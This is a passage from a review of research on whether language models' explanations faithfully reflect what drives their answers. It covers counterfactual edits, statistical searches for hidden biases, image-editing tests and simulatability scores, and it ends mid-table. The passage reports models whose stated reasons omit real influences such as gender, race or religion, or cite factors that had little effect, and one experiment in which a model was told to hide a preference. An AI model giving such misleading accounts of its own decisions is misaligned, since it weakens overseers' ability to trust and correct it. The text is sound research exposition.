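Besides omissions, comparing the two numbers can reveal stated reasons that made almost no difference to the answer. Another question asked which of two people, a Black man and a White woman, was trying to buy drugs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually declined to answer, and 54% of its explanations cited the people's social identities, often with a remark about harmful stereotypes. But it declined just as often when the question no longer mentioned race or gender, and the measured effect of social identity was only 0.02.

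GPT-4o did the reverse on the same question. It chose the person asking about prices 8% of the time in the original and 95% of the time when the identities were removed. It never cited the identities in its explanations.

Claude's explanations for the medical questions contain errors of both kinds. In one question, a 19-year-old woman with anorexia has collapsed at cheerleading practice, and Claude must choose a long-term treatment. The record describes her as alert and oriented. Removing that detail changed Claude's preferred answer from cognitive-behavioural therapy to in-patient psychiatric care. The detail had the largest effect in the question, 0.32, but Claude never cited it. Claude always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

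A small measured effect, however, is weaker evidence than a large one. In a question about a woman with an eating disorder, all three models always cited the disorder, yet removing the diagnosis had almost no effect. The citation may not be false, because the edited record still said that she refused meals and thought herself fat, and the models could infer the diagnosis from that. The automatic editor also made mistakes in 10% of the medical questions and 6% of the social ones that Matton and colleagues checked by hand.

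Luo and colleagues counted omissions and false citations separately for Qwen3.5-27B. They put effects and citation rates on a common scale within each question, then looked for concepts where the two differed by more than one standard deviation. They found 12 concepts with much more influence than the explanations implied and 25 with much less. False citations were therefore more common for this model, and a test for omissions alone would have missed about two-thirds of the mismatches.

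### Searching for influences nobody suspected

With 50 answers per version, an influence of a few percentage points disappears in the noise. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for small influences by testing each concept on hundreds or thousands of cases, with one answer to each version. Their method also proposes the concepts itself:

1. A program sorts the inputs, such as loan applications, into ten groups of similar cases and takes three from each.
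2. A language model reads those 30 cases and proposes concepts that might sway a biased decision-maker. It never sees the target model's decisions.
3. Another model writes two versions of each case, one with more of the concept and one with less. A third rejects concepts whose paired versions differ in other ways, which removed 42% of the candidates.
4. The target model decides the unaltered cases. The search drops any concept that more than 30% of its explanations already cite.
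5. The target model decides the paired versions, and the program counts the flips in each direction.
6. The search drops any concept that the reasoning cites in more than 30% of the flipped pairs, and applies a statistical test to the others.

The cases in step 5 need McNemar's test, which is designed for paired yes-or-no results. It ignores pairs in which both versions got the same decision. Suppose the target model decides 1,000 pairs of loan applications, one written formally and the other casually. In 60 pairs it approves only the formal version, and in 30 only the casual one. If tone made no difference, the 90 flips should divide about evenly. The statistic is

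(60 − 30)² ÷ (60 + 30) = 10

and the probability of a division at least this uneven by chance, the *p*-value, is about 0.0016.

A search that tries many concepts will eventually find an uneven division of flips by luck, so the result for tone is less convincing than it would be if tone were the only concept tested. To account for this, Arcuschin and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of concepts. With 24 concepts the threshold is 0.0021, and tone passes. With 40 it is 0.00125, and tone fails on the same 90 flips. Testing more concepts can therefore reveal more influences, but it can also make the test miss a real one.

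The search examines the results in stages, which gives a concept more chances to pass by luck, even if its effect later fades. To prevent this, the *p*-value threshold starts extremely low and rises as the evidence accumulates. If *t* is the share of the available cases used so far and *z* is the number of standard deviations needed to pass at the end, a concept must reach *z* ÷ √*t* to pass early. With 24 concepts, the *p*-value must be below about 0.000013 at the halfway point. Once a concept has at least 25 flips, the search abandons it if its chance of eventually passing falls below 1%. Together, the two rules reduce the resources used by about a third.

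### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues ran the search on seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). The table shows influences that passed the test but were seldom cited in the models' reasoning. Sizes are percentage-point differences in the acceptance rate.

| Task | Gender | Race or ethnicity | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
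| Hiring (1,336 résumés) | Five models, 2.8–5.1 | Five models, 2.7–5.1 | Spanish, one model, 4.0 |
| Loans (2,500 applications) | Five models, 1.5–2.8 | Two models, 2.0–6.0 | Good English, three models, 2.1–4.8; formal tone, two models, 3.3–4.4; religion, one model, 3.7 |
| University admissions (1,500 applications) | Three models, 2.6–6.0 | Four models, 2.6–5.8 | None |

Every gender effect favoured women, and every race or ethnicity effect favoured minorities. One possible explanation is that safety training overcorrects for discrimination, but the study has no direct evidence for this. The hiring task used only a software engineering job, so the direction of these effects might differ for other occupations.

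The 3.7-point religion effect in Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions favoured applicants from minority religions and amounts to about 92 extra approvals in 2,500 pairs. The reported *p*-value, about one in a million, implies that the decision flipped in roughly 350 pairs, with about 220 flips favouring the minority religion and 130 the majority one. The model's answers vary between runs, so many of those flips were probably chance. A single flipped pair, such as the two applications in which Claude judged the same debt-to-income ratio in opposite ways, is therefore weak evidence. The imbalance across all the pairs shows that religion mattered. Claude's reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped pairs.

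The published confidence intervals make the results look less certain than McNemar's test does. For 17 of the 52 reported effects, the interval includes zero. Arcuschin and colleagues calculated the intervals with a formula for two independent groups of applicants, whereas McNemar's test accounts for each pair describing the same applicant. The size of many of these effects is uncertain, but that is not a reason to dismiss them.

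The search discarded much larger influences because they appeared in the models' stated reasoning. Moving a job candidate's address to the right city raised one model's acceptance rate by 20 points, and its reasoning always discussed location. Whether the reasoning mentions a concept can also depend on the task. Good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points in a hiring test, and 79% of the responses cited it. It had a smaller effect on loan decisions, where the responses almost never mentioned it.

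Arcuschin and colleagues tested the search by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour particular applicants. The search found the preference in 34 of the 40 cases where the model was instructed to hide it, with the right direction each time, and correctly discarded all 40 where the model was instructed to state it. Its results on natural biases are less repeatable. In five runs on loans with Gemma 3 12B, it found a gender effect every time but an ethnicity effect only twice, although no two runs contradicted each other. Failing to find an influence is therefore poor evidence that none exists, and the search can't find a concept that nobody proposes.

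### The 30% threshold

A concept counts as unmentioned if the model's reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the flipped pairs. This threshold is lenient. If the reasoning cited religion in 40% of the flipped pairs, the search would classify religion as mentioned, although most of the affected applicants would see no reference to it. However, only 8.2% of the concepts tested were near the threshold, with citation rates between 20% and 40% on flipped pairs.

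The definition of a citation matters more. A statement that a factor is irrelevant counts as citing it, even if the factor then changes the decision. Grok often wrote such statements about loan applicants' backgrounds. For one race-related concept, it mentioned race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions, the search discarded 87% of the concepts for Grok at the first check and reported no hidden influences. Grok's explanations did give readers more warning, but an explanation that dismisses ethnicity as irrelevant is unfaithful if ethnicity still affects the outcome.

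Reasoning models disclosed influences more often than ordinary models in the cue tests, but not in the search. Chua and Evans found that reasoning models reported following a professor's planted opinion far more often than ordinary ones. Arcuschin and colleagues used the loan applications to compare QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with an ordinary model built on the same base. Both models openly cited about 97% of the influences that passed the statistical test, and each left three uncited. They suggest that a model can easily detect and report an explicit cue, while a preference absorbed in training is harder to put into words. One pair of models on one task can't settle this, but good results on planted cues can't be assumed to carry over to natural influences.

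### Editing what a model claims to see

A vision-language model answers questions about images, and its explanations cite objects and their features. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, test those explanations by editing whatever the model says it relied on:

1. Ask the model a question about a photograph, then ask which visual feature led to its answer.
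2. Have a language model extract the feature and write an instruction for changing it.
3. Have an image editor make the change and leave the rest of the scene alone.
4. Ask the original question about the edited image, and ask for a new explanation.
5. Have a judge model give the new answer 1 point if it fits the change and 0 if not, and do the same for the new explanation.

Each feature's score is the product of the two marks, so both the answer and the explanation must be right. The overall score is the average of the feature scores.

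On 120 questions about everyday photographs, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.67 and four open models scored between 0.44 and 0.56. But replacing the language model that extracts the features and judges the answers lowered Gemini's score to 0.56, a drop as large as the gap between Gemini and the best open models. Changing the image editor made much less difference.

The 2025 version treats a cited feature as necessary for the answer, which is often too strict. Suppose a model labels a man a doctor and cites his stethoscope and white coat as reasons. If the editor replaces the stethoscope with headphones, the coat may still justify the answer. As with the applicant who had two faults, a judge who expects the answer to change would wrongly fail the explanation.

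*EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) revised the rule so that the answer may now stay the same if the remaining evidence supports it, provided that the new explanation no longer cites the removed feature. It also added an automatic check on the edits, in which a program outlines the target object and requires a change in more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline and less than 30% of those outside. The second limit is loose, since an edit could alter a quarter of the background and still pass. Even so, the check agreed with two human annotators about 90% and 95% of the time on whether an edit was valid.

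The new benchmark has 300 questions on everyday scenes, driving and the positions of objects. Six models scored between 0.44 and 0.60, with Gemini 2.5 Flash again the highest, and all six did worst on the spatial questions. They generally updated their answers more reliably than their explanations. In one failure, a model identified a racket and cited its strings as the reason. After the editor replaced the strings with a solid surface like a paddle's, the model gave the same answer and cited the strings again.

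The second explanation in that case is false because the edited image contains no strings. It is less clear what this implies about the first explanation. The model may have ignored the surface both times and described what rackets usually look like, or it may have used the strings in the original image and misread the edited one. Ding and colleagues count either as a failure, since their test measures whether the model's answers and explanations stay consistent with what is visible.

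The revised rule also accepts some false citations. Suppose a model identifies a car by its shape alone but cites the headlights. The editor removes them, the model still answers "car", and its new explanation cites the tyres. Both marks are 1, although the first explanation cited a feature that had no effect on the answer.

### False citations and omissions

The three methods differ in which faults they can find, mainly because they choose what to edit in different ways.

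| Method | What it edits | False citations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal concept faithfulness | Every concept on a list drawn from the question | Yes, as a high citation rate with a small effect | Yes, as a low citation rate with a large effect |
| Automated search | Concepts that a language model proposes | No | Yes, including small ones, if the reasoning seldom cites them |
| Explanation-driven image tests | Only what the explanation cites | Some, mainly where the answer should have changed | No |

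An image model that recognised doctors by their sex could pass every test of what it says about stethoscopes, because none of those tests would change the sex of the person in the photograph. Causal concept faithfulness covers both omitted causes and stated reasons that had little effect, but its overall score combines the two, so an auditor needs the separate figures for each concept. It also requires many answers to every version of every question, so it is poorly suited to finding an effect as small as 3.7 points.

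Claude said it refused one of the two loan applications because of an insurmountable debt-to-income ratio, but the search never changed that ratio. The search shows that religion influenced Claude's decisions across the 2,500 applications. Testing whether the ratio also influenced them would require a separate set of edits.

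## Whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model

Another way to test Claude's remark about the insurmountable debt-to-income ratio is to show it to someone and ask them to predict Claude's decisions on other applications. A reader who believes the remark will predict refusals for other applicants with the same ratio, and running Claude on those applications shows whether the reader is right. This reader is a simulator, a person or model that tries to predict the target model's answer to a counterfactual input. The tester doesn't need to list concepts or measure each one's effect, because they judge the explanation only by the predictions it makes possible.

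### Precision and generality

In 2023, Chen and colleagues introduced this kind of test for explanations written in ordinary prose. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich containing bacon, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, with the explanation that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. This is factually correct, but it misleads readers about how GPT-4 answers related questions. They would expect it to answer that pork belly is also hard to find in Casablanca, but it gave the opposite answer.

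The test has three steps:

1. Language models write follow-up questions that a reader could probably answer from the explanation, ten for each explanation in the main task.
2. People read the original question, the answer and the explanation, and decide what answer to each follow-up these imply. They discard any follow-up for which no answer is implied.
3. The target model answers the remaining questions.

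Let *C* be the set of remaining questions, *h*(*x*′) the answer that the simulator infers for question *x*′, and *f*(*x*′) the target model's actual answer. The two measures are:

- precision = the share of questions in *C* for which *h*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*′)
- generality = 1 − the average of α(*x*′, *x*″) over all pairs of questions in *C*

where α measures how similar two questions are, for instance by the words they share. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it settles a wider variety of questions. General explanations were neither more nor less precise than narrow ones, so a tester needs both numbers.

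People often disagree about what an explanation implies. One model explained that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators inferred that the model would also compare lifespans to decide whether turtles can outlive sharks. Others pointed out that the explanation doesn't give the lifespan of turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues therefore told annotators to accept a follow-up question only if the explanation, together with common knowledge, logically implied an answer. Annotators still agreed at most moderately.

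Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of 77% to 84% on yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, and 85% to 93% when the task was to choose the better of two replies to an online post. Chains of thought were about as precise as explanations written after the answer.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether bad explanations score lower on precision. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and made it argue for the answer it had rejected. Precision was 83.4% for the normal explanations and 38.2% for the forced ones. The test can detect explanations for the wrong answer, but this doesn't show that it can reliably rank two ordinary explanations.

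### Precision and plausibility

For each question, the two models each gave a chain of thought and an after-the-fact explanation. People rated how plausible these four explanations were, judging their factual correctness and logical coherence. Chen and colleagues calculated the correlation between plausibility and precision within each question, then averaged it across questions. The average was 0.012, while the correlation between different people's plausibility ratings was 0.388.

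Choosing the most convincing of the four explanations would thus not have helped a reader find one that predicted its model well. This result does not show that human-like explanations are less accurate than others, which would require a negative correlation. It also does not show whether plausibility is a useful guide across different questions.

Chen and colleagues argue that noise can't explain the result because the annotators agreed with one another (0.388) far more than plausibility correlated with precision. However, their agreement measures only the noise in the plausibility ratings. About 59% of the follow-up questions were usable, so each precision score was based on about six answers. Random error in those scores would pull the correlation towards zero and could hide a weak relationship. Chen and colleagues also suggest that training models to please human raters may not make their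 explanations more precise. That is a reasonable inference, but they did not train any models to test it.

### Why the test needs a baseline

A precision of 80% may have little to do with the explanation. Most people would expect a competent model to say that penguins can swim, whatever it had written about birds. Chen and colleagues did not measure how well simulators predict without an explanation, so we can't tell from their figures how much the explanation helped.

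The simulator makes each prediction twice, first without the explanation and then with it. Both times it sees the original case, the target model's answer and the new case. The simulatability gain is *A*₁ − *A*₀, where *A*₀ is the simulator's accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ is its accuracy with it.

The gain has less room to grow when the simulator is already accurate. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide it by the largest improvement possible. Without the explanation the simulator is wrong in a share 1 − *A*₀ of cases, and with it in a share 1 − *A*₁. The fraction of its errors that disappears is

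((1 − *A*₀) − (1 − *A*₁)) ÷ (1 − *A*₀) = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) ÷ (1 − *A*₀)

The normalized simulatability gain is the proportion by which explanations reduce an observer's errors in predicting the model. If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86, errors in 1,000 predictions fall from 200 to 140, so the gain is 60 ÷ 200 = 0.30. The same six-point rise from 0.60 would give a gain of 0.15. A score of 1 means that the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means that they made no difference overall, and a negative score means that they caused more errors than they prevented.

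The score measures net improvement, so explanations that correct 60 errors and cause none score the same as explanations that correct 100 and cause 40. It is also unstable when the baseline is high, because a rise in accuracy from 0.98 to 0.99 gives a score of 0.50 even though it is only ten more correct predictions in 1,000.

### Results for 18 models

In January 2026, Mayne and colleagues applied this measure to 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff departures, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. The cases in each pair differ in at most two features, except in the dilemmas, where they differ in the numbers of each kind of person. Five language models acted as simulators. The table shows some of the results,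 averaged over the simulators.

| Target model | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Every model's explanations helped an observer predict its behavior, with normalized gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models generally explained themselves better, but Gemma 3 4B scored highest overall despite being much smaller than the commercial models. Letting Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.2 reason for longer made little or no difference.

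The averages are more favourable than the results on some individual datasets. The normalized gain was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where several small models scored below zero. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% there, so its explanations made simulators considerably worse at predicting it. Two models tested on questions about social stereotypes also had low scores, 9.4% and 2.9%. Models may have learned to give respectable reasons on moral and social questions regardless of what drives their answers.

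Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators made the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases across the ten models for which they report a rate, and the smallest models had the highest rates. The label is somewhat too strong, because it includes cases that the simulators would have got wrong even without the explanation.

In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose what a car with failed brakes should do. The car could continue into a concrete barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving into a crossing with people on it. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve. Both choices killed the men, although its explanation was about steering. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same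 reversal after citing a principle against actively causing harm. Each model answered each version only once, so chance could explain either reversal, but both fit a preference for sparing women, which neither explanation mentioned.

In the income task, highly misleading explanations were 60% more common when the person's education changed than when it stayed the same, while changes in sensitive characteristics (race, sex or age) made almost no difference. Mayne and colleagues suggest that explanations mislead mostly because models struggle to put complicated reasons into words. In individual cases, though, an explanation may still omit a sensitive characteristic that affected the prediction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a White woman who had never married earned over $50,000. Its explanation cited mainly her executive job and mentioned neither her race nor her marital status. It reversed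 its prediction for a Black, divorced woman with the same job. Because both characteristics changed, it is unclear from this pair which one mattered.

### The limit set by random answers

No explanation can make a model fully predictable if the model gives different answers to the same question. To measure this limit, Mayne and colleagues ran two target models repeatedly and calculated the score of an imaginary simulator that always predicts the model's most common answer.

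| Target model | Actual normalized gain | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 35.6% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34.9% | 91.0% |

Qwen 3 32B falls 64.4 points short of a perfect score, and randomness accounts for 22.2 of those points, or about a third. The share for Gemma 3 27B is about a seventh. Most of the simulators' remaining errors therefore have other causes.

A fully faithful explanation would indicate when the answer could have gone either way. In a dilemma with five deaths on each side, GPT-5.2 said that its choice was arbitrary. The test gave no credit for this, because checking the statement would require many answers to the same question and the main experiment collected only one.

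The commercial models' stated confidence gives some indication of how much their explanations help an observer predict them. For Claude Opus 4.5, the explanation improved simulators' accuracy by 16.8 points when the model reported high confidence, 8.9 when it reported medium confidence and 2.9 when it reported low confidence. Across all 18 models, however, answers given with high confidence were no more likely to be correct.

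### Do models know something about themselves?

An explanation might help a simulator without revealing anything about the target model. For example, any sensible discussion of heart disease could point the simulator to the symptoms that matter. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer to the same case. They compared the top three models in each family and left out simulators related to the models involved.

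| Target models | Normalized gain, own explanation | Normalized gain, another model's explanation | Advantage in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |

A case about staff departures shows where the advantage comes from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a recently hired saleswoman would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation mainly cited her short time at the company, while Claude's cited low pay in an entry-level job for someone of her age and education. In the altered case, she had more education and had worked there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five simulators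 predicted the target model's new answer correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given the other model's.

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about their own decisions that an outside observer lacks. Their argument runs as follows:

1. If explanations help only by supplying generally relevant information, another capable model's explanation should help just as much.
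2. A model's own explanation helps more, even when the other model is stronger.
3. So the model's own explanation contains information specific to that model.
4. The model has this information because it has access to its own decision process.

The results support the first three steps, but the effect is small. Another model's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of what helps the simulator is general. For the GPT-5 models, an advantage of 4.3 points amounts to roughly 12 more correct predictions in 1,000.

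Step 4 is harder to establish because a reasoning model might be using the chain of thought it has written, which an outsider could use equally well if given the text. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Gemma 3 models do not write such reasoning and still had an advantage, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off.

Another possibility is that the same associations shape both a model's decisions and its explanations. A model that strongly associates short service with resignation will tend to predict that new employees will leave and to mention short service when discussing them. It can do both without observing its own decision process. The replacement explanations can't rule this out, because the other model was explaining its own answer and wasn't asked to study the target. A fairer comparison would give an outside model a record of the target's previous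 decisions and ask it to explain the next one. If shared associations were behind the self-explanation, it would still be useful to a reader, but calling it self-knowledge would be misleading.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets a stricter standard, that a model must report on its own state better than another model with the same outside information could. It tests this with sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted other models'.

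There is better evidence for self-knowledge after special training. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained several models to describe a target model's internal processes, and the target described itself more accurately than the other models did, even more capable ones. The other models had a chance to study the target in this case. But the ability often had to come from training, so the result doesn't show that models use it in ordinary self-explanations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the overall evidence mixed, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but neither universal nor reliable.

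### The choice of simulator

The same explanations can look more or less useful depending on which model reads them. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, explanations raised Qwen 3 32B's accuracy as a simulator from 65.0% to 76.9%, but raised Gemini 3 Flash's only from 79.4% to 84.2%. The difference is smaller, but remains, when the gains are measured as reductions in each simulator's errors, which were 34% for Qwen and 23% for Gemini. Gemini was tested on a smaller sample. The simulators agreed fairly well on which target models explained themselves best, so the ranking is more dependable than any single score.

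Some of the gain comes from correcting the simulators' own tendency to predict changes that did not occur. When the target model had kept its answer, simulators without the explanation wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases, perhaps because they treated any edit as relevant to the answer. With the explanation, they made this error in 12% to 20% of cases.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* used general-knowledge questions and varied both the simulator and the way of altering the question. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the weaker simulator and GPT-4.1 the stronger one. Language models wrote some of the follow-up questions, and the rest changed the original in a set way, such as turning "all birds" into "some birds". The table gives the gain in percentage points when GPT-4 was the target model. The simulator models read GPT-4's chains of thought, while 28 human participants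 read a mixture of chains of thought and explanations written after the answer.

| Follow-up question | Weaker simulator | Stronger simulator | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4 | 33.1 | 14.9 | 1.0 |
| Key term replaced | 33.2 | 15.1 | 4.0 |
| Quantity or degree changed | 31.1 | 23.4 | 2.0 |
| Assumption reversed | 30.7 | 18.6 | 4.0 |
| Relevant facts added | 21.5 | 1.0 | 6.0 |

Explanations barely helped the stronger simulator on questions with added relevant facts, because it already predicted 82% of those answers correctly without an explanation. People, however, gained most from the explanations on those questions. A tester could therefore make the same explanations look nearly useless or quite valuable by choosing different questions.

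The language models' gains are also partly a product of the scoring. These simulators could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong prediction. On the questions written by GPT-4, the weaker simulator guessed 56.6% of the time without the explanation and 91.4% with it. Its accuracy when it did guess rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%. If that accuracy had not risen at all, the extra guesses alone would have produced about 29 points of the 33-point gain.

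Participants had to make a prediction every time, and explanations raised their overall accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The difference is 14 correct predictions out of 700, which is small enough to be chance. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and took it to mean that the model would call police work dangerous. The paper gives this as an example of how a persuasive detail can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. A large rise in confidence with little rise in accuracy is a serious problem for anyone who relies on explanations to supervise an AI system.

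### Feature scores against self-written reasons

Simulation lets a tester compare very different kinds of explanation. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) put feature scores into words and compared them with the target models' own written reasons. Three small models from 2024 or earlier answered questions about passages of text. The simulator, GPT-5 mini, then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The figures are gains in percentage points, counting only exact matches.

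| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Highest-scoring sentence, quoted in a template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Highest-scoring feature, reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Highest-scoring word, in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Quoting a whole sentence helped the simulator far more than naming a word, and smoother wording did not make up for missing information. When the feature scores pointed to a sentence, they also did better than the models' after-the-fact reasons.

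The large gains for chains of thought may not all come from learning how the model makes decisions. In one published example, the new question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the chain of thought already includes the fact that the passage doesn't mention such an office. The simulator could predict from this alone that the target model would decline to answer. Hong and Roth also gave the simulator one model's chain of thought and asked it to predict a different model. Llama's text still produced an average gain of 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 when the simulator predicted Llama itself. About three-quarters of the benefit was therefore not specific to Llama, which fits the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for self-explanations.

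The ranking of explanation types doesn't carry over to other tasks. For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations written for users consistently helped simulators more than chains of thought did. The chains of thought were more than five times as long on average, so the simulators may have had trouble finding the reasons that mattered.

### Predicting free text

A simulator can guess a yes or a no, but it can hardly guess the exact wording of a news summary. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, therefore split each explanation into small units of information. If a model explains that a summary should include the main event, the date and any quotations, those are three units. A new article is a suitable test if it contains all of them. Precision is then

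units that appear in the model's new output ÷ units in the explanation

A summary of the new article that gave the event and the date but no quotation would score two-thirds.

When people did the scoring, GPT-4 Turbo's explanations had a precision of 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries and 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions. When Limpijankit and colleagues showed the model its original explanation while generating new outputs, precision rose to 1.00. This suggests that the medical scores were low because the model did not follow its own explanations. The medical test was also less reliable, because the program split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, against 96% for news, and only 52 of the 90 altered medical questions were suitable.

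In the news experiment, a reader could have predicted much of a summary's content without the explanation, because almost any summary mentions the main event. A baseline without explanations would have shown this. Chen and colleagues had suggested a design that might handle this problem better, in which the simulator must pick the model's real output from a set of fakes.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, turned free text back into a yes-or-no question about whether a particular edit would change how often the model does a particular thing. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing a function that returns random numbers, and it misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. When an automated investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. A claim that an edit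 matters counts as true if the edit changed the behavior's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was 15 points or less. The false claims are hard to dismiss by common sense, because each of those edits seemed promising enough for the investigator to try.

Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not improve the simulator's predictions on this test, whether the simulator was a Claude, GPT or Gemini model. The tools' output usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but one tool's output identified the feature as the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that affected the behaviour.

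Self-explanations might also help less with behaviour like this than with the patient records Mayne and colleagues used. Doctors commonly cite age and blood pressure when they explain a diagnosis, so a model that gives conventional reasons will often be right about what changes its answer. Karvonen and colleagues searched real conversations for unexpected behaviour, and a conventional explanation of a wrong number range would not mention the names of the inputs.

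## Whether the tests themselves can be trusted

A faithfulness test can also give wrong results, and these errors are hard to detect because nobody knows the true reasons for most of a large model's decisions. Researchers therefore can't check a new faithfulness test against known answers, the way doctors can check a new blood test against a biopsy. Asking people which explanations seem right would only measure plausibility.

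*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that the word-insertion test avoids part of the problem, because an inserted word that changes the decision is a known influence. Researchers can therefore tell when an explanation omits it. To grade the test itself, they need a set of explanations they already know to be true or false.

### Models with known reasons

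Researchers can create such explanations by supplying the model's reasons themselves, most quickly through a prompt. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) adds information to mathematical and factual questions to provoke particular kinds of unfaithful reasoning, then checks whether its faithfulness scores respond as expected. This check relies on the prompt having had the intended effect.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained models to decide according to randomly generated preferences. Because the preferences were random, a model couldn't describe them correctly just by giving conventional reasons. After 1,000 training steps, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 0.82 on its decisions but only about 0.25 on the faithfulness of its self-reports. After 3,000 steps, the scores were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to describe itself. The two versions make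 similar decisions but differ greatly in how faithfully they explain them, so a good faithfulness test should be able to tell them apart.

### Two reasons for the same answer

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, built a benchmark from pairs of edited models that give the same answer for different reasons. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", one copy of a model receives the new fact that she is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Both should answer no. For the first copy, "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is the true explanation, and the sentence about a lawyer is false. The benchmark has four tasks:

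| Task | Example question | What differs between the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Is Rihanna a singer? | Whether she is a researcher or a lawyer |
| Analogy | Athens is to Greece as Paris is to which country? | Whether Paris is the capital of France or just a city there |
| Object counting | How many of countertop, grape and kiwifruit are fruits? | Whether the grape or the countertop is a fruit |
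| Multi-step reasoning | Do more people today descend from Genghis Khan than from Julius Caesar? | Whether Genghis Khan had seven children or eleven |

A test scores both explanations on the same copy of the model. Its diagnosticity, a measure that Chan and colleagues had introduced for heat maps, is

*D* = (number of pairs in which *F*(true explanation) > *F*(false explanation)) ÷ (number of pairs)

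where *F* is the score that the test gives. A test that produced random numbers would get about 0.5.

Zaman and Srivastava graded seven tests. Four, proposed by Lanham and colleagues in 2023, alter the model's chain of thought instead of its input. Early answering cuts the text short, filler tokens replace it with dots, and a third test adds a mistake. If the model used its chain of thought, these three changes should make its answer less certain. The fourth test rewords the text, which should not change the answer. The fifth and sixth tests are the word-insertion test and a form of simulatability. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) introduced the seventh, CC-SHAP, which calculates how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns.

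The table gives the diagnosticity for two small models from 2024, Qwen 2.5 7B first and Gemma 2 9B second.

| Test | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
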